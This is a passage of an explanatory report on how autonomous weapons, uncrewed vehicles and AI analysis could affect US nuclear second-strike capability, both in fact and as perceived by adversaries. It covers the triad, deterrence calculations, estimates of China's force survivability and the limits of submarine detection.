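# How autonomous weapons could affect US second-strike capability, in fact and in the eyes of adversaries

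## What is a second-strike capability, and where do autonomous weapons come in?

A second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States maintains it with missiles in silos and on submarines, bombers, and a command system meant to keep working under attack. Autonomous weapons can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. They could affect the US capability in fact, by helping an enemy find nuclear forces, destroy them or cut them off from their orders. They could also affect it in the eyes of adversaries, whose leaders might come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that an attack using these weapons would work.

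### Why the ability to strike back deters

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear exchange, and a second strike is the retaliation. Strategists worry most about a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy so much of the other side's nuclear force that the attacker could bear the retaliation. In a bad enough crisis, a leader who expected such a strike to succeed might prefer it to waiting. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a first strike would be suicidal against an opponent whose forces would survive and retaliate.

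Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959) that a nuclear force deters only if it can survive an attack, receive the decision to retaliate and get through the enemy's defences. He doubted that the US bombers of the 1950s could count on doing all three. Many of his contemporaries, by contrast, assumed that two sides with hydrogen bombs would deter each other more or less automatically. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, also cite him for the point that mutual vulnerability offered "every inducement to both powers to reduce the chance of accidental war".

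In a 1960 line that Horowitz and colleagues quote, the economist Thomas Schelling called the balance between two rivals stable only if neither could destroy the other's means of retaliation by attacking first. Analysts now use the term "strategic stability" for a situation in which no nuclear state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Schelling's condition implies that the safety of the United States depends partly on its adversaries' confidence in their own retaliatory forces.

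A state can have nuclear weapons without having a second-strike capability, and that capability can change within a few years. The nuclear scholar Austin Long gives the Soviet Union as an example in *History, Strategy, and Technology* (2026). By his account, the Soviet strategic force in 1962 was small and had very poor survivability (the chance that a weapon or command link still works after a first strike). By the end of that decade, it had roughly matched the US force in numbers and had become much harder to destroy.

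Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, considers regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). If he is right, a disarming strike would probably come in the middle of a war rather than without warning. More submarines would be at sea and more bombers on alert than on an ordinary day, but conventional fighting might already have degraded sensors and communications.

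### The US triad

The US nuclear triad consists of strategic land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The land-based missiles are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), each kept in an underground silo. The missile submarines are nuclear-powered and carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. In August 2026 US officials gave the totals as about 400 ICBMs, 140 bombers and 14 missile submarines. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads. It counts about 1,770 of these as deployed, including about 100 tactical bombs in Europe, and the rest as a reserve.

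| Leg | Launchers (officials, August 2026) | Deployed warheads (Kristensen and colleagues) | Main way of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | about 400 | 400 | hardened silos |
| Missile submarines | 14 | about 970 | concealment at sea |
| Bombers | about 140 | 300, at bomber bases | taking off in time |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reproduces the treaty count for September 2022, which lists only 66 nuclear-capable bombers (46 B-52s and 20 B-2s). The officials' figure of 140 presumably includes the whole heavy bomber fleet, even B-1s, which no longer have a nuclear role, so the smaller number is the relevant one for retaliation.

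Hardened silos help protect ICBMs from attack. *America’s Strategic Deterrent*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that argues for strong nuclear forces, rates the ICBMs as highly survivable against everything except multiple strikes by high-yield nuclear warheads. This is a large exception because Russia has such warheads and silos do not move. The stronger argument for silos is that an attacker would need a great many warheads to destroy them, and so could not disarm the United States by quietly destroying only its bombers and submarines. ICBMs also allow launch on warning, which means firing them when sensors report an attack, before it lands. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force could build 120 new silos for Sentinel, the replacement missile.

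Missile submarines survive because they are hard to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking alongside Lalwani, said this is because the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, and the boats are built to be quiet. Most analysts therefore regard submarines as the most survivable leg of the nuclear triad. But this protects only boats at sea. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, with figures from about 2021, counted 12 of the 14 US missile submarines as operational and four or five on "hard alert", ready to fire from their patrol areas.

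Bombers are fragile on the ground, where they have neither the concrete that protects missile silos nor the ocean that hides submarines. To survive, they must leave their bases before an attack arrives, which requires both warning and preparation. Kristensen and colleagues note that US bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, so these would have to be loaded first. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, raised the possibility of an attack without that warning.

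The triad is valuable because these protections have little in common. A new sensor that exposed submarines, for example, would not make silos more vulnerable. Russia and China also rely on mobile launchers, which the United States does not use. These vehicles carry and fire ballistic missiles, and survive by moving and hiding. US politicians long considered it unacceptable to drive nuclear missiles around the country, Winter-Levy said. In 2023, however, a congressional commission recommended that the government consider it.

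All three legs of the triad are due for replacement. *STRATDELA #48*, a digest of nuclear news (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026), reported on 1 December that the first Columbia-class missile submarine was back on track for delivery in 2028 and that the new B-21 bomber had demonstrated a weapon release. The forces that autonomous weapons might threaten in the 2030s will therefore differ from today's.

None of the legs can retaliate without the nuclear command system, which consists of the sensors, people, command posts and communications that detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far nuclear states are bringing AI into these systems, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists this as an area of growing uncertainty.

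### No treaty limits since February 2026

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, until it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Shortly before then, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) pointed out that the treaty's expiry would leave the two countries' deployed strategic weapons without limits for the first time since 1972.

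The United States and Russia could now move several hundred warheads each from storage onto existing missiles and aircraft. Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent this way, according to an estimate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Crews could arm bombers within hours or days. US second-strike capability could weaken because Russia would have more warheads to aim at US silos, but it could also strengthen because each US submarine that survived an attack could carry more warheads.

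The loss of information may matter as much. Under New START, the United States and Russia completed 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The last official US count, as of 1 March 2023, was 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. Since then, each government has had to rely more on its own intelligence to judge what the other has.

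### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No agreed international definition exists, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The US definition comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and it turns on who chooses the target:

- An **autonomous weapon** can select and engage targets by itself after activation. It remains autonomous if an operator watches and can stop it; the Pentagon then calls it operator-supervised.
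- A **semi-autonomous weapon** engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still track them, time the shot and home in on its own.
- A **remotely operated platform** has an operator at a distance who actively controls it. Most of what people call drones belong here.

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator has to choose its targets. Choosing a particular flotilla is narrow enough for a weapon to be semi-autonomous, because a flotilla counts as a specific target group, but choosing a type of vessel is not. A torpedo that homes in on one submarine picked by the crew that fired it is semi-autonomous. An armed vehicle programmed to patrol an area and attack any missile submarine it met would be autonomous.

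The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons, so it leaves out much of what worries nuclear analysts. For example, an unarmed, uncrewed underwater vehicle could trail a submarine, which means following it continuously once it has been located so that it could be attacked at any moment. Software could also search sonar recordings or satellite images for traces of a submarine or a mobile launcher. Neither is an autonomous weapon, but either could do more to endanger a nuclear force than an armed drone could.

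Officials add to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive's earlier version neither required a human in the loop nor banned autonomous weapons. The current version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior review of most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

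These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego 2026). No revised directive appears to have been published by early December.

A weapon may be able to do more on its own than its owners allow. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission unaided, but an operator reportedly still approves each attack. A foreign intelligence service can observe the hardware far more easily than the rules for using it, so it may well assume the more dangerous case, in which the drones attack without approval.

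Experts disagree about which fielded weapons qualify as autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U attack drone autonomous, and Just Security repeats reports that it can find, select and strike targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, maintains that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but it also describes the V2U as fully autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radar emitters, arguably met the US definition in the early 1990s. Autonomy against targets that broadcast their position is thus decades old, but the crews of missile submarines and mobile launchers try to avoid detection.

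### Why drones, autonomous weapons and AI analysis get lumped together

Part of the reason is loose language. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's official mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", a phrase that covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones.

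A better reason to consider these technologies together is that each might help with a different step in destroying a hidden missile. An attacker has to detect the missile, identify it, track it and hit it before it moves, and the attempt fails if any step fails. AI analysis might help with detection, uncrewed vehicles with tracking and autonomous weapons with the attack. Horowitz and colleagues accordingly discuss data-sifting algorithms and vehicles that shadow submarines in the same passage. CSIS would go further and count software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon itself.

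The distinctions still matter for judging US second-strike capability, because we can infer little about one technology from success with another. Cheap piloted drones have already hit bombers on the ground, but that is no evidence that a machine can follow a submarine across an ocean. Countermeasures also differ. An adversary can jam a piloted drone's radio link, but against AI analysis it would do better to feed the sensors false signals.

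### Three ways to defeat retaliation

Lalwani lists three ways to undermine a rival's second-strike capability, and autonomous weapons could in principle contribute to each.

To destroy US nuclear forces, an attacker would have to hit silos, bombers and submarines at nearly the same time. Large numbers of cheap drones could attack the bombers, and long-endurance underwater vehicles could in theory wait for submarines or follow them.

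An attacker could prevent retaliation by cutting the command system, since missiles that survive a first strike are no use if no valid order reaches them. The targets would be sensors, command posts and communications, some of which are less hardened than a silo.

An attacker could use missile defences to **intercept the retaliatory missiles** after launch. Autonomy is least controversial here, because interception often leaves no time for a person to approve each shot, and the Pentagon already exempts some operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from senior review. But those are local defences for bases, ships and vehicles, and stopping intercontinental missiles is much harder.

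An attacker could combine the three. A missile defence too thin to stop a full US salvo might stop the few missiles left after a first strike, especially if broken communications caused them to arrive a few at a time. How many missiles would have to get through to deter an attack depends on how much damage the attacker's leaders would accept.

Everything so far concerns actual capability, meaning what would survive, receive its orders and reach its targets. Deterrence works through perceived capability, which is what an adversary's leaders believe about the same things. Their beliefs can be wrong. If they underestimate the US force, they may attack and suffer retaliation they had ruled out. A weakened force may also go on deterring them for years because they overestimate it.

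Horowitz and colleagues suspect that beliefs about the vulnerability of nuclear forces will change before the vulnerability itself does. They write that automation may enable better attacks on these forces or, "more likely yet, be seen to enable" them. Secrecy makes such beliefs hard to correct. A navy that had learned to follow US missile submarines would have good reason to hide it, but a navy might also gain from hinting at this ability without having it. The US government could disprove a false claim only by revealing how its submarines stay hidden.

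## How much must survive, and how much must an adversary believe survives?

Actual and perceived second-strike capability depend on the same calculation, but an adversary's leaders use their own estimates in it. Even a small chance of retaliation can deter a leader who can stay at peace, but a leader who expects a nuclear attack anyway is much harder to deter.

### The survival calculation

For each leg of the triad, multiply the number of warheads by three probabilities, then add up the legs:

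**Expected retaliation = sum over legs of (warheads × chance of surviving × chance of receiving the order × chance of arriving)**

The chance of arriving is the chance that the missile or aircraft works and gets past the enemy's defences. The example below reuses the deployed warhead counts from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues. The probabilities are illustrations, not estimates, and assume a surprise attack in which the US does not launch its ICBMs before the strike lands.

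| Leg | Deployed warheads | Chance of surviving | Chance of receiving the order | Chance of arriving | Warheads expected to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 400 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 29 |
| Missile submarines | 970 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 419 |
| Bombers | 300 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Total | 1,670 | | | | 460 |

Submarines supply about 90 percent of the retaliation here. If the attacker destroyed all of them, about 41 warheads would still arrive. Damage to the command system could reduce retaliation almost as much. If it cut each leg's chance of receiving the order from 0.8 to 0.1, only about 58 warheads would arrive, even though the attacker had destroyed no additional weapons.

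A missile's chance of surviving an attack depends partly on launch policy. The chance is lower if the missile rides out the attack than if it is launched on warning, according to St. Ledger (2017) in *Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists*, a primer from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

US Strategic Command, which plans US nuclear operations, uses a similar formula but leaves out the chance of receiving the order. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a 2020 instruction that the command released under the Freedom of Information Act. The command calculates a weapon's probability of arrival by multiplying its chance of surviving to launch, its reliability and its chance of penetrating defences, with a small correction for hitting terrain on the way. The military services must separately measure how often crews receive a valid order and carry it out in time,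 but the formula excludes this figure. Hayes gives the example of a missile with a reliability of 0.90 whose crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving and acting on the order. The chance that the crew acts and the missile works is 0.765.

Planners can reasonably leave the order out when comparing weapons, but not when assessing whether the country could retaliate. Hayes worries that the omission gives commanders false confidence. The probability that the order gets through is also very hard to estimate, so the 0.8 in the table is probably its least trustworthy figure. Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, argued in 1987 that no single probability could describe wartime communications, because links would fail and recover from one minute to the next as aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and the attack disrupted the atmosphere.

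### Independent and shared causes of loss

The expected number of surviving warheads does not show the probability of no retaliation, the outcome an attacker most wants. Suppose the United States has eight missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, four survive. The chance that none survives is 0.5 to the eighth power, or about 0.4 percent. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the chance of destroying all eight is about 43 percent. To be 95 percent sure of destroying all eight, the attacker would need about a 99.4 percent chance of destroying each one.

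These figures assume that losing one submarine doesn't make losing another more likely. That might be roughly true if the attacker had to find and trail each submarine separately, but not if a single discovery, such as a new way of detecting submarines, exposed them all.

If there is also a 5 percent chance of such a breakthrough, and a breakthrough lets the attacker destroy every boat, the chance of losing all eight becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.004), or about 5.4 percent. This assumes that in the other 95 percent of cases, each boat still has an independent 0.5 chance of being destroyed.

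| Attacker's chance against each boat | Chance of losing all eight, independent causes only | Chance of losing all eight, with a 5% chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 46% |

In the first row, the breakthrough accounts for nearly all of the risk. It makes total loss about 14 times as likely, but the average number of surviving boats barely reflects this, falling only from 4 to 3.8. In the second row, the breakthrough matters little because the attacker was already likely to succeed against each boat.

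More submarines would not remove the 5 percent risk from a breakthrough. With 16 boats at sea and a 0.5 chance of losing each, independent losses would destroy the whole force only about 0.0015 percent of the time, but the breakthrough risk would be unchanged. The triad's other two legs are a better safeguard against that risk. Cold War planners took it seriously. *Strategic Offensive Weapons Employment in the Time Period About 1975*, by the Pentagon analysis group WSEG, lists new methods for spreading targets across different weapon systems in case one suffered a "system-wide catastrophic failure".

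The legs of the triad still share a command system, and Hayes argues that the official measures should account for failures in that system that affect several legs. The 5 percent figure for submarines is only an assumption. The next section examines the evidence about submarine detection to assess whether autonomous vehicles could bring about anything like such a breakthrough.

### How small a chance of retaliation can deter?

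Consider a leader who can either attack or leave things as they are. The threat of retaliation deters the attack if:

**believed chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > gain from attacking**

Deterrence depends on the adversary leader's own estimate of the chance of retaliation, which reflects both perceived US capability and whether the leader thinks the US president would choose to retaliate. Glaser and Fetter (2016), two scholars of nuclear strategy, write that the expected costs of retaliation must exceed the benefits of the action being deterred.

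Nuclear retaliation would do so much damage that even a small perceived chance of it can deter an attack. Suppose a leader thinks losing several cities would be 50 times as bad as winning the war would be good. That leader would be deterred if they believed the chance of retaliation was above 2 percent. In the submarine example, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each boat would still face a 57 percent chance that at least one survived, without accounting for a possible breakthrough.

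Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, reasoned in much the same way. He held that 5 percent credibility of US retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu Riqiang, 2013), a study of China's nuclear strategy, cites this rule. The rule concerns Washington's willingness to retaliate on Europe's behalf as well as the survival of its weapons, so it does not translate directly into a number of submarines that must survive.

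Analysts disagree about how much damage retaliation must do:

- Sisson (2021), in *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence*, counts a second-strike capability as sufficient if the state can return any nuclear weapon onto the other side's territory.
- McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that real political leaders would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder".
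- Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, wanted to be able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. US analysts calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads.

McNamara's standard is a poor guide to what deters. Glaser and Fetter point out that it largely reflected the point at which more warheads would add little damage, not a study of what Soviet leaders would tolerate. It also left out the effects of fire. Later estimates that included them found that about 70 one-megaton weapons could kill 20 percent of the Soviet population, and that about 40 could kill the same share of the US population.

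US policy requires more surviving weapons than deterrence alone would. The Atlantic Council notes that the United States rules out deterring by targeting civilians, and so needs a large arsenal that can absorb an attack and still destroy military targets. An adversary could therefore prevent the United States from carrying out its war plans and still have strong reason to fear retaliation. Under the made-up figures above, if the United States lost all its submarines, 41 warheads would still arrive, which is far too few for a large military target list but easily enough to destroy the attacker's main cities.

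Wu argues that "first strike uncertainty", the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation, helps to deter only if it is high enough. China tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and soon had bombs and missiles it could deliver, but the Soviet Union still threatened it with nuclear attack in 1969. Soviet leaders could not have been certain of destroying every Chinese weapon. Either they thought the chance of retaliation was too small to matter or they never meant to attack. In both cases, a few hard-to-find weapons did not prevent nuclear threats.

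### A leader who expects an attack anyway

The deterrence condition compares attacking with keeping the status quo. In a severe crisis, a leader may no longer believe the status quo can be kept. Glaser and Fetter describe the choice as between "possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering a second strike". The enemy's second strike could seem less bad, because the leader's own attack would already have destroyed part of the enemy's force.

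Ignoring any other gains from war, striking first then looks better when:

**believed chance of an enemy first strike × damage from that strike > expected damage from retaliation**

In a memorandum, Clark Clifford, President Johnson's last defense secretary, considered a US first strike combined with missile defenses that would cut American deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 million and 40 million. A leader who counted only American deaths would prefer to strike first once the chance of a Soviet attack passed one in three if retaliation would kill 40 million, or one in twelve if it would kill 10 million.

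Clifford concluded that the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent" in such a situation. Glaser and Fetter disagree. They imply that a US leader would do very little at the risk of 10 million to 40 million deaths that the leader would not also do at the risk of 120 million. But they accept that the difference would be enormous if an all-out nuclear war happened anyway. Such a war could happen even if both countries wanted to avoid it.

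One surviving US submarine might deter an adversary who was considering an unprovoked attack, but might not deter one who expected a US attack within hours. To deter the second adversary, enough US weapons would have to survive that striking first would do little to reduce the damage to its own country. Autonomous weapons that could destroy half of the US nuclear force would therefore matter far more in a crisis than in peacetime, even if they could never disarm the United States.

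### Four combinations of fact and belief

Actual and perceived capability can each be high or low, and the danger differs in each case.

| Actual capability | Perceived capability | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Accident, or a leader who expects an attack anyway |
| High | Low | An adversary attacks in the mistaken belief that it will escape retaliation |
| Low | High | Deterrence collapses if the adversary discovers the weakness |
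| Low | Low | An adversary attacks, or uses the threat of attack to get its way |

The United States probably belongs in the first row today. Sisson wrote in 2021 that the credibility of the US arsenal was not in question, though she expected better sensors, uncrewed vehicles and AI-enabled cyberattacks to erode it.

China has moved between rows since 1969, when it was in the last one. Wu writes that after China deployed DF-3 missiles, Washington and Moscow began in the mid-1970s to believe that it had some ability to retaliate. Chinese leaders were not confident of this until the mid-1980s, when their missile forces became able to launch independently. For about a decade, China's rivals seem to have had more confidence in its ability to retaliate than its own leaders did. Wu suggests this was because foreign intelligence services can see that a missile has been deployed but can rarely tell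 whether its crew could fire it, so they assume the worst.

Wu considers this kind of gap good for stability. Each side knows its own weaknesses and tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate, so both hold back. The argument is persuasive for secretive states with small forces, but it depends on adversaries remaining uncertain and erring on the side of caution. An adversary with too much faith in its new autonomous weapons would underestimate the US ability to retaliate, and the United States could not correct that mistake merely by making its forces harder to destroy.

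Defense Priorities (2022), a think tank that favours military restraint, similarly argues that China's present buildup is meant to secure its retaliatory forces and dispel any perception of US nuclear predominance, so that Washington cannot coerce Beijing over Taiwan.

### A published calculation for China

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimates how much of China's nuclear force would survive a US first strike, now and in 2035. It uses a model from Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). Wu applied the model to hypothetical attacks by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in each case. He concluded that China must set a very low standard for effective deterrence.

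CSIS starts with China's silos. China is expected to have built about 350 new ones by the 2030s. CSIS assumes that the United States knows where the silos are and attacks them with accurate submarine-launched warheads, and that China does not launch on warning. Its figures for accuracy and silo hardness come from earlier studies. On these assumptions, China should expect none of its current silo missiles to survive. In 2035 it should expect no more than two or three to survive, even if it has filled its new silo fields. CSIS assumes that half of China's ICBMs will carry warheads in peacetime by then.

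The other legs of China's nuclear force contribute little. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times, but CSIS judges that US and allied forces would probably confine the submarines to protected waters, where their missiles could not reach most of the United States. China's bombers cannot reach it either, at least until a planned stealth bomber enters service.

Retaliation would therefore depend mainly on mobile launchers. In the model, they leave their garrisons in a crisis and disperse to underground sites, and US sensors have several opportunities to find them. Few would survive an attack that caught them in their peacetime garrisons. For the 2030s, CSIS assumes that every mobile missile brigade now deployed or in development has its full set of launchers. Even if this larger force were on high alert, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working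 warheads.

Thirty warheads would be a small share of China's arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the stockpile at about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, according to a passage quoted in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026). But 30 warheads of 425 kilotons each would still devastate American cities. *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (Li and Wu, 2024) calculates that 64 US interceptors, with four fired at each warhead, could engage only 16 warheads. If they stopped all 16, about 14 of the 30 would still arrive. Glaser and Fetter suggest that further damage might stop making the outcome significantly worse somewhere in a range that starts at ten warheads on ten cities.

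#### How much depends on detection

CSIS took its probabilities of detecting mobile launchers from Wu's 2020 study. Its maximum of 22 launchers depends on those probabilities and on the assumptions that US sensors keep improving and that Beijing remains conservative about the reliability of its own warheads.

Small changes in the chance of detection can greatly change how many launchers survive, because each launcher must escape detection more than once. Suppose 100 launchers each face three separate chances of detection, and the United States destroys every launcher it detects. If each chance is 0.3, about 34 launchers survive. At 0.5, 12 or 13 survive, and at 0.7, about 3 do. These numbers are not Wu's, but they show why two competent analysts could reach very different conclusions about the same force. According to Li and Wu, cutting or increasing either side's warheads by half would change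 China's survivability little, whereas better US intelligence could change it a lot.

Real wars are little help in choosing the right probability. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that they destroyed a mobile launcher. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the Iranian force, in its 2025 campaign against Iran. CSIS treats the Israeli campaign as the better guide because Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled drones into Iran beforehand. Wu also warned against taking reassurance from the Scud hunt, since US intelligence watches China's missiles far more closely than it watched Iraq's. But neither campaign required the attacker to find nearly every launcher at almost the same moment, as a disarming strike would.

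Glaser and Fetter were more optimistic about China's prospects, concluding in 2016 that its mobile missiles could outlast US efforts to find them if China armed enough of them and spread them widely, away from known bases. Much of the disagreement is about how China would operate its launchers in a crisis, which outsiders can only guess.

Many more silo missiles could escape destruction than CSIS calculates if China launches them before US warheads land. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), China is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, which may mean launching that early. Doing so would increase the risk of launching on a false alarm.

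CSIS does not conclude that the United States could safely attack. Washington would have to hold weapons back to deter Russia, and conventional missiles might already be scarce in a war with China. Aircraft or drones waiting over an area for a launcher to appear would need control of the air, which the United States could not count on. The need for air control applies to autonomous weapons generally, because being able to recognise a launcher without human help does not protect a drone from air defences.

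#### Why the result does not carry over to the US force

CSIS attributes China's problem mainly to how China has built its force, and does not treat it as evidence that all nuclear forces are vulnerable. The United States has no mobile launchers, so the detection probabilities that drive the Chinese result have no direct US counterpart. It relies instead on hiding its missile submarines, which are much harder to detect than China's. Li and Wu acknowledge that US nuclear submarines have a "tremendous advantage" in quietness, and note that Chinese boats must pass through narrow waters near US allies to reach the open ocean, a constraint that US boats do not share.

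The silo result applies better to the United States, since US silos are also fixed targets. But US ICBMs already carry warheads, and an attacker could not be sure of hitting them before they launched.

If the roughly 970 warheads deployed on US submarines were spread evenly across all 14 boats, each would carry about 70. A single surviving submarine would then have more than twice as many warheads as CSIS expects China's whole mobile force to have left in the 2030s.

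## Could autonomous vehicles find and follow US missile submarines?

Autonomous vehicles almost certainly cannot find and follow US missile submarines today, and probably will not be able to for the next two decades. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) and *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) both reach this conclusion. An underwater vehicle cheap enough to build by the thousand is too slow and runs out of energy too soon to follow a submarine. A vehicle that could follow one would cost almost as much as a crewed submarine. The best opposing evidence is China's progress with undersea sensors and large uncrewed submersibles. So far, these threaten US attack submarines (boats that hunt ships and other submarines) near China's coast far more than missile submarines in the open ocean.

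### From search to attack

The steps are the same as for any hidden missile. The attacker must first detect the submarine against the background noise of the sea, then classify the contact as a US missile submarine rather than a freighter, a whale or another navy's boat. It must then trail the submarine, perhaps for weeks, until the order to attack. A disarming strike requires all this for every US missile submarine at sea.

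Even a small chance of failure at each step can make an attacker unlikely to destroy every boat. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of success at each of four steps: detecting a boat, classifying it, trailing it and destroying it. It would have about a 66 percent chance of destroying any one boat, but only about a 3 percent chance of destroying all eight boats in the earlier example.

### What sonar can hear

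Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, because sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the listener, but a single passive sensor gives the direction of a noise and little idea of its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance too. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can hear the echo, so it has time to turn away.

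A passive sonar detects a submarine when:

**source level − transmission loss − background noise + array gain ≥ detection threshold**

The source level is how loud the submarine is, and the transmission loss is how much the sound fades as it travels. Array gain is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones, which lets the sonar favour sound from one direction. The detection threshold is how far a signal must stand out before the operator or software reports a submarine. All are in decibels, a scale on which adding 10 multiplies a sound's power by ten.

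The values for US submarines are secret, so this example uses made-up numbers. If the source level is 130 decibels, the background noise 65, the array gain 15 and the detection threshold 6, the sonar can detect the submarine as long as the transmission loss is no more than 74 decibels. Sound that spreads evenly in all directions loses that much over about 5 km. Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter halves the detection range to about 2.5 km. With active sonar, the sound fades on the way out and again on the way back, so doubling the range takes an improvement of about 12 decibels.

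In the real ocean, the range at which sonar can detect a submarine varies widely. Chinese naval researchers, whose work Stefanick cites, estimated the range at which US sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. They calculated that an array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, and a very large array fixed to the seabed would detect it at 5 to 63 km. For a fast submarine, which makes more noise, the upper limits rose to 49 km for the towed array and 90 km for the seabed array.

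US missile submarines patrol slowly, and Stefanick thinks the current Ohio class is probably the quietest nuclear submarine in the world. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Detection may get harder still as the sea warms, because temperature affects how sound travels. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) models this effect and finds that detection ranges shrink in most of the areas it examines.

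### Watching 30 million square kilometres

Suppose US missile submarines can patrol 30 million square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, about three times the area of the United States. To know where every submarine was at a given moment, an attacker would need enough vehicles to watch the whole area at once. The number of vehicles needed is the total area divided by the area of the circle each vehicle can watch.

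| Detection radius | Area each vehicle watches | Vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 79 km² | about 380,000 |
| 20 km | 1,257 km² | about 24,000 |
| 100 km | 31,416 km² | about 950 |

These numbers are too low, because circles cannot cover an area without overlapping. Even the most efficient arrangement takes about 20 percent more vehicles. The attacker would also need spares to cover for vehicles in transit or under repair.

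The 5 km radius is already optimistic for a small vehicle listening for a very quiet submarine. At $1 million each, 380,000 vehicles would cost $380 billion, about three times the $128 billion that Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, gave as the expected cost of the new Columbia class. A 20 km radius would require fewer vehicles, but each would need a much longer sonar array and so would be bigger and more expensive.

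Gates (2016), in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?*, applied the same reasoning to Britain's missile submarines. He argued that few of the sensors a drone can carry would detect a deeply submerged boat, and that the ranges of those few are so short that the chance of detection is negligible even with many drones. But he thought drones could help crewed anti-submarine forces.

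#### Searching on the move

An attacker could manage with far fewer vehicles if they moved around and it was willing to wait. The standard formula for a random search is:

**chance of detection = 1 − e^(−sweep width × speed × time ÷ area)**

The sweep width is twice the detection radius, and the total area searched is the sum of the areas that the vehicles sweep. If each vehicle has a detection radius of 5 km and travels at 9 km/h for 12 days, about 3,500 vehicles would have a 95 percent chance of passing within range of any particular submarine in 30 million km². The attacker would need about 5,900 vehicles for a 95 percent chance of finding all eight submarines.

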